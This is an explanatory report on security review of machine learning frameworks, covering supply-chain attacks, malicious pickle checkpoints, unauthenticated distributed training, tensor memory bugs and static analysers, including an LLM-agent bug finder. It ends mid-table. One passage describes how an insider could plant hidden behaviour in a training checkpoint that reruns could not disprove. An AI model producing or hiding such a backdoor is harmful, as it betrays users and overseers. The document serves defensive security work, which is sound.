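# Security scanning of machine learning libraries, attacks on their supply chain, and access control for training systems

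## Why machine learning software needs ordinary security review

Machine learning frameworks are software libraries that researchers and companies use to build, train and run neural networks. The best known are PyTorch, which began at Facebook, and TensorFlow, which began at Google. The script that defines a model may fit in a few hundred lines, but the framework beneath it is a large program. Debian, the Linux distribution, counts about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 lines of C++ in its copy of PyTorch 2.6.0. Code of that size contains mistakes, and some of them are vulnerabilities, which are bugs or design choices that let someone make a system do what its owner did not permit.

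The public CVE catalogue assigns numbers to individual published vulnerabilities, and the public CWE catalogue assigns them to types of weakness, such as an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of its data. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, searched the records of five deep learning projects up to January 2023. They gathered 443 official CVEs and classified 3,049 vulnerabilities, so most of those they classified had no CVE number. Because their search terms included words like "crash" and "overflow", the larger figure probably includes bugs that an attacker couldn't use.

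### The layers of a training run

To fine-tune a language model, a researcher takes a model that somebody else trained and trains it further on her own data. She starts with a Python script that imports PyTorch, names a dataset and sets a few options. Anyone who can edit the script, the shared repository behind it or the Python installation could copy her data or the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which largely determine what it does. They could also make a small edit that causes the model to train slightly wrong, and she might blame her own method. Attackers can also exploit certain files that, as Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* explains, run every time Python starts, even if the program never imports the package that installed them.

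The Python interface passes tensors to native code, the C++ and CUDA code that does the framework's heavy computation. A tensor is a multidimensional array of numbers together with its shape, number type, memory layout and device. The native code has to check those properties before it reads or writes memory, because C++ does not enforce such checks. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, warn that in C and C++ a minor memory error can let an attacker crash a program, corrupt or extract data, or gain extra privileges. To attack the native code, someone needs only a way to supply a file or request that the program will process, not an account on the machine.

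PyTorch in turn relies on other packages, called its dependencies. Most Python dependencies come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering the stages from data collection to serving a finished model. The projects declare 4,664 packages directly and require 11,508 in total. The code totals about 392 million lines, nearly four-fifths of them from packages that the operator never chose. A single training run uses only part of this software, but the count omits the indirect dependencies of the C and C++ projects.

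The maintainer of any of those packages could publish a version that attacks the researcher's machine, and so could someone who stole the maintainer's credential (a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system). This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or files they obtain from others. The attacker may be trying to steal more credentials. In early 2026, attackers used a tampered release of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, to collect cloud credentials and login keys.

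Next she downloads the model. Loading it involves deserialization, which rebuilds program objects from stored or transmitted bytes. Many PyTorch models use pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, which can run code when it is loaded. Whoever uploaded the file, or took over the uploader's account, may therefore gain remote code execution, the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. PyTorch's maintainers write that "Pytorch models are programs", and TensorFlow's maintainers take the same view in their own security policy. They also warn that if a program uses a value from a saved model to build a file path, a malicious file can redirect what the program reads or writes. An uploader can also alter the model's weights without including any code.

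PyTorch reaches its users through a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software (often called CI/CD). Pipelines hold publishing credentials, so an intruder can slip code into a release that carries a valid signature, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. Pipelines also have computing power worth stealing. PyTorch's pipeline needs GPUs, the processors that do most machine learning arithmetic, because much of PyTorch can run only on them. The pipeline has to run contributors' code to test it, so the maintainers require approval before it runs tests for outsiders. They build each release from scratch on a temporary machine and keep the publishing credentials out of the repository's secret store. For everyday tests they allow shared caches and some reused machines, which are less secure but save time.

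A large training run uses many GPUs, on machines that a job scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns. The machines exchange results over a network through features such as PyTorch's distributed package, which has no authorization or encryption. It accepts connections from anywhere and executes the work it receives. TensorFlow's server behaves the same way, and the maintainers of both libraries give performance as the reason. Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run code with the researcher's permissions, whether that person is another customer of a shared cluster, an intruder on a neighbouring machine or a disgruntled colleague. An administrator of the scheduler can do so without exploiting any flaw. An attacker with this access could steal computing power, copy checkpoints (saved states of the weights) or change the model.

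A silent change to the model would be especially hard to prove afterwards. With ordinary software, an outsider can often compile the same source code again and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the two files. This doesn't work for training because GPUs add numbers in varying order, rounding makes the order matter, and the differences grow over millions of steps. Even without tampering, two runs produce different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that an attacker inside a training cluster could produce a checkpoint with hidden behaviour and valid records of origin, and that a mismatch with a clean rerun would not prove tampering. They propose using hashes to verify repeatable stages such as data preparation, which would leave only the training step unverified. No one yet has a method for checking that step at the scale of the largest runs, so protection depends largely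 on keeping attackers out.

### What each kind of scan examines

Static analysis examines code for faults without running it. A simple tool searches for dangerous functions, and a more capable one follows a value through the program to see where it can end up. Black and colleagues note that these tools struggle with authentication and access control, and that nearly all of them produce false alarms. Fuzzing runs code on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. It gives few false alarms, because each report comes with an input that caused a failure, but a fuzzer typically detects only obvious failures such as crashes.

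Dependency scanning lists the packages in a project and compares their versions with public records of vulnerabilities. One record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), describes a vulnerability in PyTorch before version 2.10.0, where a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory even under the loader's restricted setting. The vulnerability has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Secret scanning searches code and configuration for passwords, keys and tokens left in readable form.

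Model-file scanning checks a stored model for signs of harmful code before anyone loads it. For example, the open-source tool Picklescan parses pickle files and looks for suspicious imports (The Hacker News, *PyTorch* coverage, December 2025).

These scans do little to control who can log in to a cluster or how much an attacker can reach with a stolen credential. Controlling both depends on least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

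### The argument for equal review

Machine learning frameworks are ordinary code, which is a reason to hold them to the same security standard as a web browser or a database. They parse files, allocate memory and open network connections, and they fail in the same ways as other software. Early evidence came from *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017), in which Xiao, Li and colleagues at the security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities examined three toolkits. TensorFlow 1.2.1 had more than 887,000 lines of code and depended on 97 Python modules. Torch7, a forerunner of PyTorch, had more than 590,000 lines and depended on 48 Lua modules. Caffe 1.0 was the smallest at 127,000 lines but depended on 137 libraries.

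The team found dozens of flaws. Fifteen received CVE numbers, and all 15 were in dependencies. Eleven were in OpenCV, a library that Caffe and the team's version of Torch used to read images. The rest were in two other image libraries, the numerical package NumPy and a Python module for sound files. Twelve of the 15 could crash or hang a program, and the other three were overflows, which can let an input overwrite memory.

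NumPy's padding function looped forever when it received an empty list, so a specially made sound file could hang a sample TensorFlow program for classifying city noises. OpenCV's reader for BMP images set aside 1,024 bytes for the colour table but took the table's length from the image itself, so an image that declared a longer table overwrote adjacent memory. Xiao and colleagues used that flaw to get a remote command line on a machine running one of Caffe's sample programs. They also pointed out that an attacker who can write to the right place in memory can change the classifier's answer directly. Researchers had put far more effort into fooling models with subtly altered images.

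The study was preliminary, and it found so many of the bugs in OpenCV partly because the team chose a version of Torch with OpenCV added, since standard Torch read few image formats. The results also don't show that the frameworks' own code was free of bugs, because the fuzzers worked badly on the models themselves. A coverage-guided fuzzer looks for inputs that take new paths through a program, but almost every image takes the same path through a digit classifier, and an error such as a division by zero can stay hidden. Image parsing still produces vulnerabilities. The *PyTorch* page of the threat feed CraftedSignal lists CVE-2026-65918, in which a malicious GIF makes torchvision, PyTorch's image library, read beyond its memory.

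Xiao and colleagues identified malformed inputs, training data and model files as ways to attack machine learning software. Such files often come from strangers. The researchers also noticed that a framework and an ordinary image viewer sometimes parse the same file differently, so a person who checks a dataset by eye may not see what the model will learn from.

The code that opens such files tends to run with wide access. A training job has to read the dataset, write checkpoints and connect to other machines, and an attacker who takes over the job gains the same access. A flaw in an image reader that would be a nuisance on a home computer can expose a company's model weights when a training job uses that reader.

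A flaw in a component also reaches everyone who uses it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models to about 21,000 references in more than 5,000 code repositories, and found that developers commonly relied on the framework's defaults for safety or switched safeguards off. Fixes reach users less reliably. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page covers what appears to be the same PyTorch flaw that OSV scores at 8.8. Debian has fixed it in its development branches, but two released versions remain vulnerable, and Debian classes it as a minor issue in those versions. Delay has also become more dangerous because, according to Real Python, AI-assisted analysis has made it easy to turn a published fix into a working attack, sometimes within hours.

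### Research code in trusted settings

One objection is that research code runs only in trusted settings, on an internal network among colleagues who know one another. Framework maintainers base their security policies on that assumption. PyTorch's maintainers intend its distributed features for internal communication only, and they do not count the lack of checks as a vulnerability. TensorFlow's maintainers count a flaw as a vulnerability only if it arises in a use they have declared safe. They consider it safe to read an untrusted PNG or WAV file, but not to read an untrusted video or load an untrusted model. In January 2026 the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, accepted ngxson's *security* (2026), a change that narrowed what the project counts as a vulnerability.

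This is reasonable because a distributed training system is designed to run the code its users send, and checking every message would slow it down. If an operator connects such a system to an open network, patching PyTorch is the wrong fix.

But the disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability has left users with contradictory advice. The University of California, San Francisco, alerted its staff to remote code execution in PyTorch's distributed features under the heading *Critical Vulnerability in PyTorch*. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, on PyTorch's developer forum, a user had upgraded because a scanner flagged what seems to be the same problem, but got the same warning again. A reply pointed to a CVE entry that the catalogue had since rejected, perhaps because PyTorch's policy excludes such cases. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063*, the record for a related flaw,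 notes that several parties dispute it as "intended behavior". Under the definition given earlier, which includes design choices, these features are vulnerable wherever the network is less private than their designers assumed.

A private network is a weak reason to skip security review, because software running on it still installs packages from PyPI and loads models and data from the internet. Strangers' files can therefore get in even if no stranger connects to the network. Xiao and colleagues considered a much more closed case, a camera whose software sees only the pictures from its own sensor. They judged the risk lower but still present, because someone can tamper with the sensor, and if the camera sends its pictures to a server, an attacker can work out the protocol and contact the server directly. A trusted setting also does not protect against people who misuse their legitimate access.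 The libraries' maintainers do not treat such a setting as an excuse for carelessness. PyTorch's maintainers advise users to run untrusted models in a sandbox (an isolated environment), grant only the permissions strictly required and keep libraries up to date. TensorFlow's maintainers leave it to whoever runs the service to isolate one customer's models from another's, so someone has to check that the operator has done it.

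### What official guidance asks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from the same premise as the argument above. AI systems inherit "much of the same risk" as any other digital system, write Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Their document, NIST SP 800-218A, adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general framework for secure software development. Among the tasks with high priority, organisations should:

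- protect training pipelines and model registries according to least privilege, and watch continuously for secrets in plain text;
- permit only indirect access to weights, and consider barring people from them altogether;
- scan and test acquired models before use;
- monitor vulnerability databases for entries on the frameworks and libraries they build with.

The guidance also gives high priority to carrying out code review or code analysis, but only medium priority to the earlier step of deciding whether to use them. It gives low priority to safer formats for storing models and only suggests that readers "consider" them. That looks mild compared with the instruction from PyTorch's maintainers never to load an untrusted checkpoint with the restricted setting off. The guidance is voluntary outside government and does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems. NIST's earlier minimum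 standard, by Black and colleagues, does not cover the specialised testing that machine learning code requires, but treats it as an addition to the minimum, so the ordinary checks still apply.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has made some of this law by setting cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", which include software as well as hardware. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, but not routine bugs. Under the timetable on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours from learning of the problem to send a first warning, and 72 hours to follow it with a complete notification. For a vulnerability, the last report is due no more than 14 days after a fix is available, and for a severe incident it is due within a month. According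 to TechTarget, introducing malicious code into a product counts as a severe incident, so a company that shipped a product containing a poisoned package would probably have to report it. The full product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page.

Much machine learning software is open source. The Act has a separate category, the steward, for organisations other than manufacturers that give sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use. *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to put in place a documented cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says they must also report to the extent that they take part in development, although the agency's *Single Reporting Platform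 (SRP)* page adds "once applicable". A foundation that supports a framework could well be a steward. A laboratory's in-house training system appears to fall outside the reporting duty because nobody offers it on the EU market.

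## Memory and input-checking bugs in TensorFlow and PyTorch

### From a Python call to native code

Most functions in a framework's Python interface do little of the work themselves. For example, TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.CudnnRNNV3* runs a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence one step at a time. Its machine-generated Python wrapper, in *gen_cudnn_rnn_ops.py*, passes the caller's arguments to native code, which looks up the operation's registration. The registration is a C++ declaration that lists the inputs and their number types and attaches a shape function. The shape function works out the dimensions of the result before any arithmetic happens, and it should reject inputs whose dimensions don't fit. A routine called the kernel then does the arithmetic, in this case by calling cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network routines. PyTorch works similarly. Its Python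 functions pass tensors to C++ operators, which run a kernel on the CPU or GPU.

A TensorFlow kernel needs its own input checks because a check in a shape function doesn't protect every call. TensorFlow can assemble operations into a graph before running them, or run each one as soon as Python reaches it. The second way, called eager mode, has been the default since version 2 and skips the shape functions. TensorFlow's maintainers expect this to have little effect on security, but they advise against serving models in eager mode, partly because it is slower.

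### What happens without a check

A kernel receives the address of a block of memory and calculates positions in it from the tensor's shape. If a tensor holds three 4-byte numbers, its data fill bytes 0 to 11. A kernel that accepts an index of 5 will read bytes 20 to 23, which are outside the tensor's data. This out-of-bounds read can crash the program or put unrelated data into the result. If the kernel writes to those bytes instead, the out-of-bounds write can corrupt other data and, in the worst case, let an attacker run code. A kernel can also go out of bounds if it expects the wrong number type, since one that expects three 8-byte numbers will read 24 bytes from the 12-byte block.

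Integer overflow happens when a result is too large for the integer type that stores it. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, and larger results usually wrap around. A tensor of 65,536 by 65,537 has 4,295,032,832 elements, but in 32 bits the product wraps around to 65,536. If a kernel reserves memory for 65,536 elements and then fills the whole tensor, it writes far beyond the end of the block.

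Kernels also divide by dimensions and step sizes, and an empty tensor has a dimension of size zero. Python normally reports division by zero as an error that the program can handle, but on common server processors, an integer division by zero in native code can crash the whole process, including Python.

### A rank-1 input where the code needs rank 3

Qihoo 360 found CVE-2021-41221, a missing check in the shape functions of TensorFlow's cuDNN operations. *Access to invalid memory during shape inference in Cudnn ops* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2021) describes the bug. The recurrent network operation takes the network's starting state in an input tensor called `input_h`, which should have three dimensions. The shape function reads the number of units from the third dimension, but before the fix it didn't check that this dimension existed. Qihoo's example supplied a list containing one number,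 which has only one dimension.

TensorFlow stores a shape as a list with one entry per dimension. According to the source code in TensorFlow's *shape_inference.h*, each entry is a pointer, the memory address of an object that holds the dimension's size. A pointer takes 8 bytes on a 64-bit machine. C++ counts from 0, so the third dimension is entry 2:

| Entry | Bytes from the start of the list | Contents when the rank is 1 |
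|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–7 | Pointer to the only dimension, of size 1 |
| 1 | 8–15 | Memory outside the list |
| 2 | 16–23 | Memory outside the list, which the code reads as the third dimension |

The function `Dim` fetches the entry. A comment above it gives the permitted range of indices, but no code enforces that range. Bytes 16 to 23 may hold padding, the memory allocator's records or part of another object. TensorFlow treats them as an address, and when it tries to read the number of units from that address, it may crash or read an unrelated value. The main input had the same problem, because the code took the batch size from entry 1, which for a rank-1 input is the 8 bytes just after the list.

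The function `WithRank` prevents this bug. A call such as `WithRank(input_h_shape, 3, &checked_shape)` compares the actual rank, 1, with the required rank, 3, and returns an error, so the shape function stops before it reads anything. If TensorFlow doesn't know the rank yet, the check passes, and `Dim` then returns a marker for an unknown dimension without reading the list. `WithRank` was already available to the developers, since an older copy of TensorFlow's C++ file uses it in a neighbouring operation.

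TensorFlow's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.7.0 and in updates to three older versions. Its severity score is 7.8 out of 10, for an attack that needs local access and some privileges but could do serious damage. The GitHub Advisory Database assigns it two CWE types that both describe copying or writing past the end of a buffer, although the code shown in the advisory only reads memory. Many counts of vulnerability types are based on labels like these, so small differences between categories mean little.

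### The study of 683 vulnerabilities

The most detailed breakdown of such bugs is *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2023), by Harzevili, Shin and colleagues. They covered TensorFlow, PyTorch, the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy, the data library pandas, and two libraries for older machine learning methods, scikit-learn and mlpack. They searched the projects' histories up to 1 September 2021 for security-related words, which gave 5,609 candidate changes. After reading the code changes and linked discussions, they kept 683 vulnerabilities, including 250 in TensorFlow, 149 in NumPy and 75 in PyTorch. At the time, the seven libraries had 36 CVE numbers between them, all for TensorFlow.

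| Type | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management | 226 | 33% | Memory leaks, null pointers |
| Numeric | 198 | 29% | Integer overflow, division by zero |
| Buffer | 96 | 14% | Out-of-bounds reads and writes |
| Uninitialized resource | 54 | 8% | Use of a variable before it has a value |
| Concurrency | 47 | 7% | Two threads changing the same data |
| Other | 62 | 9% | |

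According to the study's tables, the largest group, memory management, is less alarming than its size suggests because 133 of its 226 cases are leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Nearly half of the leaks are in NumPy, and TensorFlow had only six leaks. TensorFlow's main problems were 63 integer overflows, 49 buffer errors and 25 null pointer errors, in which a program follows an address that points to nothing. Integer overflow was also the most common numeric fault in PyTorch, with 18 cases.

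Harzevili and colleagues attributed 31% of the vulnerabilities to data type mistakes, among which they counted missing checks on tensors, and 30% to memory handling. Missing checks on the properties of tensors and arrays were the most frequent single cause in TensorFlow, with 42 cases, and in PyTorch, with 14. The researchers name missing checks as the most frequent single cause, but their tables show that poor memory management was more common across all seven libraries, with 112 cases to 73.

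Developers most often fixed these bugs by adding a check, which they did in 155 cases. In 78 of those, the new check tested the properties of a tensor or array, as `WithRank` does. Other fixes released memory correctly or replaced a 32-bit integer with a 64-bit one. Some code already had a check, but it missed invalid inputs. For example, one TensorFlow operation took an axis number for which −1 was valid, but its check also accepted lower values, which made the operation access memory before the start of the buffer.

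Tests often missed faults of this kind. In an earlier version of the study under the same title, Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2022) inserted small faults modelled on real vulnerabilities into TensorFlow's kernels. The existing tests failed to catch more than 1,000 of them, and TensorFlow's developers confirmed the result.

The study is a better guide to how programmers make mistakes than to how much danger users face. Harzevili and colleagues did not score severity and counted many bugs that an attacker would struggle to use. About 30% of the cases used up memory or other resources, 46% crashed the program and 22% produced unexpected results. The symptoms do not include data theft or code execution, though some of the buffer errors might have allowed either.

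### Newer counts

That study's data end before most of TensorFlow's CVEs appeared. Lai and colleagues counted a cumulative 34 CVEs in 2020, 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023. Their wider search, which included bugs without CVE numbers, found 2,154 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and 217 in PyTorch, while the earlier study found 250 and 75. Sixteen more months of development explain part of the gap, but the two teams also used different search terms and criteria for including bugs.

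In *An Analysis of Software Vulnerabilities and Weaknesses in Machine Learning Libraries*, Dias and Cordeiro of the University of São Paulo used automatic tools instead of manual reading. They scanned 273 repositories from a popular list of machine learning software with CodeQL and Dependabot, GitHub's tools for static analysis and dependency scanning. CodeQL reported 606 weaknesses in the projects' own code, 352 of them of high or critical severity. Dependabot reported nearly eight times as many vulnerabilities in dependencies, 4,789, of which about two-fifths were high or critical.

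Dias and Cordeiro did not check individually whether these alerts were real faults, and they warn that the total may overstate the risk when a project never uses the vulnerable part of a dependency. Their counts of weakness types are even harder to interpret because they added related entries from the CWE hierarchy to each finding. Nine weaknesses specific to Struts, a framework for Java web applications, each appear exactly 553 times, although the study covers Python libraries. Dias and Cordeiro suggest that some libraries may inherit these weaknesses from Struts-based systems, but the identical totals seem more likely to come from the added entries. Those entries may also have inflated the 4,612 reported occurrences of poor handling of memory buffers.

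Debian lists 25 PyTorch CVEs numbered 2025, mostly crashes, memory errors and wrong results in individual functions. Of the 11 numbered 2026, ten concern loading saved models and other stored files. This change does not necessarily mean that kernels have become safer, because the people who report bugs may be looking elsewhere. The totals also vary by source, and stack.watch's *Pytorch Pytorch* counted only 16 PyTorch vulnerabilities for 2025.

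### The dispute over severity

To trigger CVE-2021-41221, someone has to write a call that passes a tensor with the wrong number of dimensions. In an ordinary program, the model's author fixes that number in the code, so an attacker would have to change the program. Anyone who can do that can already read its files, copy its data and run commands, so a memory bug adds little to what they can do.

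TensorFlow's maintainers treat models as programs, and they recognize memory corruption in an operation as a security issue only when an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. They ask anyone who reports such a bug to demonstrate it on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to explain who could exploit it and what they would gain. CVE-2021-41221 would probably not qualify today, because a working model would not pass a rank-1 tensor to the affected operation. A drop in TensorFlow CVEs could therefore result from a stricter policy as well as from better code.

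PyTorch developed its position later. Its policy in version 1.13.1, *Reporting Security Issues*, was seven lines long and did not mention untrusted models. By version 2.6.0, PyTorch's maintainers had added the warning that models are programs and said that the risks described in their advice on secure use do not count as vulnerabilities.

Other people can still obtain a CVE number for a bug that the maintainers regard as harmless. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch is vulnerable to memory corruption through its torch.jit.script function* (2025) repeats a description of one flaw as "critical" but lists scores of 5.3 and 1.9 for it, from two versions of the same scoring system. An attacker would need local access to exploit the flaw. stack.watch lists a score of 5.3 for a PyTorch function that gave wrong distances, and 7.5 for a Python name error during compilation, because the error could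 stop a program. A developer who ran into that name error would normally see a message and change the code.

Harzevili and colleagues instead assume that outsiders will send malformed input to a library, deliberately or by accident, and they recommend fuzzing to find the missing checks. The assumption is reasonable for widely used libraries, because their maintainers can't know which arguments each application accepts from outsiders. A bug report also usually shows one way to trigger a fault, and an application may expose another. But the assumption doesn't justify a high severity score for every function that crashes on a malformed argument.

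A flaw is much harder to dispute when the attacker only has to supply a file. One example is CVE-2026-24747, the checkpoint flaw in PyTorch's restricted loading mode. *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), in the GitHub Advisory Database, bases its score on an attacker who has no access to the victim's machine and only needs to get the victim to load the file. Alexander Lent wrote on Red Hat Bugzilla that flaws in this mode are "real security issues for our users" because people expect the function to be safe.

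### When a crash in a kernel matters

A crash matters most when a stranger can cause it in a program that other people depend on. If a public service accepts text, converts it to tensors and runs a fixed model, its customers choose the words and the length of the text but not the rank of the tensor, so they couldn't trigger CVE-2021-41221. They might be able to trigger an integer overflow in a kernel that multiplies lengths. One request could stop the service for everyone, and the attacker could send it again after each restart. An out-of-bounds read could be worse, because the reply might include another customer's data. A service that accepts raw tensors is more exposed, because its customers choose the shapes and number types. The operator can reduce the risk by rejecting unexpected shapes, types and sizes before they reach the framework.

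Operators also need software that still receives fixes. PyTorch's maintainers plan no more security patches for TorchServe, their server for running models. By default, TorchServe accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but an operator can open it to a network. One of the 2026 CVEs that Debian lists affects every version of TorchServe.

On a shared cluster, the effect of a crash depends on how the operator separates users. If each job runs in its own process, a crash ends only the job that caused it. But TensorFlow's ModelServer can run several customers' models together, and one model could crash the whole server. TensorFlow's maintainers do not count this as a vulnerability, because a model can exhaust a server in many other ways and operators can limit requests or restart the server automatically. Restarting does not address stolen data, however, and repairing individual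 kernels would not be enough to protect the other customers, since an uploaded model can already run code inside the service. Even if the operator isolates each customer's models, the customers may share a GPU, and the maintainers warn that attackers might use hardware flaws to leak data from other people's programs or tamper with those programs.

For a researcher working alone with her own code and data, a crash is an ordinary bug, and she loses only the work since her last checkpoint and corrects the call. A kernel that silently returns a wrong number could do more harm, because the error can end up in a published result even without an attacker. According to stack.watch, one of PyTorch's pooling functions, which shrink an image by summarizing small regions of it, gave inconsistent results after compilation in versions before 2.7.0.

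## How well static analysis finds bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow

Static analysers try to find bugs automatically without running the program, much as a careful reader can spot the missing rank check behind CVE-2021-41221 in TensorFlow's code. Their success depends largely on how much of a program's structure they work out before they look for faults.

### From matching text to following values

Flawfinder and RATS, two older analysers for C and C++, search code as plain text for the names of more than 200 functions that programmers often misuse, such as those that copy a string without checking its length. They are quick, and they work even on code that doesn't compile. But they flag these functions even where the programmer has used them safely, and they miss any bug that doesn't involve a function on the list. A list of risky standard functions doesn't help with the TensorFlow bug, because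 `Dim`, which reads the dimension, is TensorFlow's own function.

Other tools, such as the Python security checker Bandit, parse the code into a syntax tree, which records the structure of each statement, including the function it calls and the arguments it passes. Bandit can therefore distinguish a call from a comment that mentions the same function, and it can flag only the calls that turn on a certain option.

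A syntax tree does not show what happens when the program runs, so an analyser also needs the control flow (the order in which statements can run) and the data flow (the route each value takes through the program). Suppose a function returns early if a tensor is empty, and later divides by the tensor's size. An analyser that follows control flow can work out that the division is never by zero, whereas a pattern matcher has to flag every division or none. Cppcheck, an open-source tool for C and C++, does a little control-flow and data-flow analysis within single functions.

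Facebook's Infer and the LLVM compiler project's Clang Static Analyzer also follow values from one function into another. Programs often check a value in one function and use it in another, so an analyser that examines each function separately will misjudge many of these uses. Infer tracks the range of values an index could take and compares it with the size of the buffer, so it can report an index that ranges from 0 to 5 in a buffer with three entries.

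To find the TensorFlow bug, an analyser would have to follow `input_h` from the operation's inputs to `Dim` and confirm that no call to `WithRank` comes in between. It would also need a rule written for `Dim`, because a general tool wouldn't require a rank check there.

Deep analysis takes a lot of computation. Each `if` can double the number of paths through a program, so 20 in a row can create more than a million. Analysers therefore simplify, which makes them miss some faults and report others that can't happen.

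### A rule that spans two languages

Following values across functions still doesn't help if the analyser reads only one of the languages involved. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bug in PyTorch's EmbeddingBag. The operation fetches rows from a table of vectors and combines each group of rows, called a bag, into one vector. When the list of row numbers, `input`, is one-dimensional, a second tensor called `offsets` marks where each bag begins. If `input` is [4, 1, 7, 2, 9] and `offsets` is [0, 2], the first bag holds rows 4 and 1, and the second holds rows 7, 2 and 9. This only makes sense if `offsets` is one-dimensional too.

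The Python interface checked tensor rank, and the C++ code underneath relied on that check without repeating it. Tensors of the wrong rank could therefore reach code written only for valid ones. Someone found the bug in 2023 by calling the native operator directly, which crashed the program silently.

Neither Bandit nor the Clang Static Analyzer can detect that C++ code fails to enforce a rule about tensor rank when the rule appears only in the Python function. Bandit doesn't analyze the C++ code, and the Clang Static Analyzer doesn't have the rule, without which the C++ code looks reasonable because it works for tensors of the right rank. Reporting every tensor that reaches a kernel without a check would produce so many false warnings that developers would soon ignore them, because many kernels safely rely on checks elsewhere.

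### Five tools and 410 known bugs

In *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested conventional analysers, before language models took over some of this work. Much the same team had earlier counted 683 vulnerabilities in seven libraries. For this study they collected 410 bug fixes (245 from TensorFlow, 60 from the framework MXNet, 58 from PyTorch and 47 from mlpack). They ran Flawfinder, RATS, Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang Static Analyzer on the affected files as they were before each fix. When a warning pointed to a line that the fix changed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether it described the bug that the fix addressed.

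The five tools together missed more than 98% of the 410 bugs by any of the paper's counts, which range from four to six bugs found. The paper's abstract gives six, or 1.5%, although it prints the percentage as "0.01%", apparently the fraction 0.01 with a percent sign added. The abstract of the conference version, *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, gives five, and the main text of both versions gives four. The tables list matches in six different files.

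Only Flawfinder and RATS, the simplest tools, issued warnings that matched known bugs. The Clang Static Analyzer issued 270 warnings, more than any other tool, but none matched a known bug.

At least one of the six matches looks like luck. TensorFlow's developers had fixed a stack overflow by raising the memory for each thread from 2 to 8 megabytes. The line they changed included a call to `StrCat`, a TensorFlow helper that joins pieces of text. Flawfinder flagged the call because its name matches that of a function Microsoft bans for unsafe copying. The warning had nothing to do with the thread's memory, but the researchers counted it as a detection.

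Many of the bugs depended on conventions inside the libraries. In one TensorFlow memory leak, the `OP_REQUIRES` macro ends the function when it detects a malformed PNG image, so the function never reaches the call that would release the image's memory. To report the leak, an analyser has to treat the macro as a possible exit and have a rule for TensorFlow's own clean-up function. Cppcheck has no such rule, and its control-flow analysis is too simple to follow the early exit.

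Shiri Harzevili and colleagues contrast their result with a test by Lipp and colleagues, in which analysers found between 20% and 53% of the bugs in 27 conventional projects. The gap is wide enough to suggest that machine learning libraries are harder to analyse, but the comparison is loose. Lipp and colleagues took their bugs from CVE records, while the machine learning sample came from a keyword search of code changes. The conference version of the machine learning paper uses "vulnerability" for any software defect, and the sample includes, for example, 45 race conditions and 43 memory leaks. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues also ran the tools only on the files that each fix changed, which may have made analysers that follow values from file to file less effective.

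### How PHOENIX follows a tensor between languages

Yang and colleagues built PHOENIX to find bugs like the one in EmbeddingBag. It starts from 56 examples of what can go wrong. Forty are past PyTorch bug fixes, ten for each of four common kinds of tensor bug, and 16 come from the 2025 edition of the CWE list of most dangerous weaknesses. A language model, GPT-5.4, then works through each example in four roles, which the researchers call agents:

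1. The summary agent turns the example into a short description of a bug pattern. It generalizes from a specific fix, or narrows a broad CWE entry to the way that weakness could appear in tensor code.
2. The extraction agent names one function or other symbol to search for in PyTorch, and a search program fetches the matching code. If the search finds nothing, the agent tries another name, up to three attempts in all, and PHOENIX then abandons the example.
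3. The generation agent describes the fetched code in a compact notation.
4. The analysis agent reads that description and reports either a bug, with its symptom and a suggested fix, or no bug.

The notation is an intermediate representation, a term from compiler design for a simplified description of a program that is easier to analyse than the source code. A compiler's version has to cover everything the program does. PHOENIX's covers only the points where information about a tensor passes from one place to another. Each of these is a "semantic bridge" with five parts, written ⟨E_src, E_dst, T, Φ, Γ⟩. A bridge for EmbeddingBag might look like this:

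| Part | Meaning | Possible entry for EmbeddingBag |
|---|---|---|
| E_src | Where the information comes from, with its language | `offsets` in the Python function |
| E_dst | Where it goes | `offsets` in the C++ function |
| T | Type of transfer, such as data, guard (a check) or allocation | Guard |
| Φ | Properties that must hold, such as shape, number type or device | One dimension when `input` has one |
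| Γ | File names and the code itself | The relevant part of `EmbeddingBag.cpp` |

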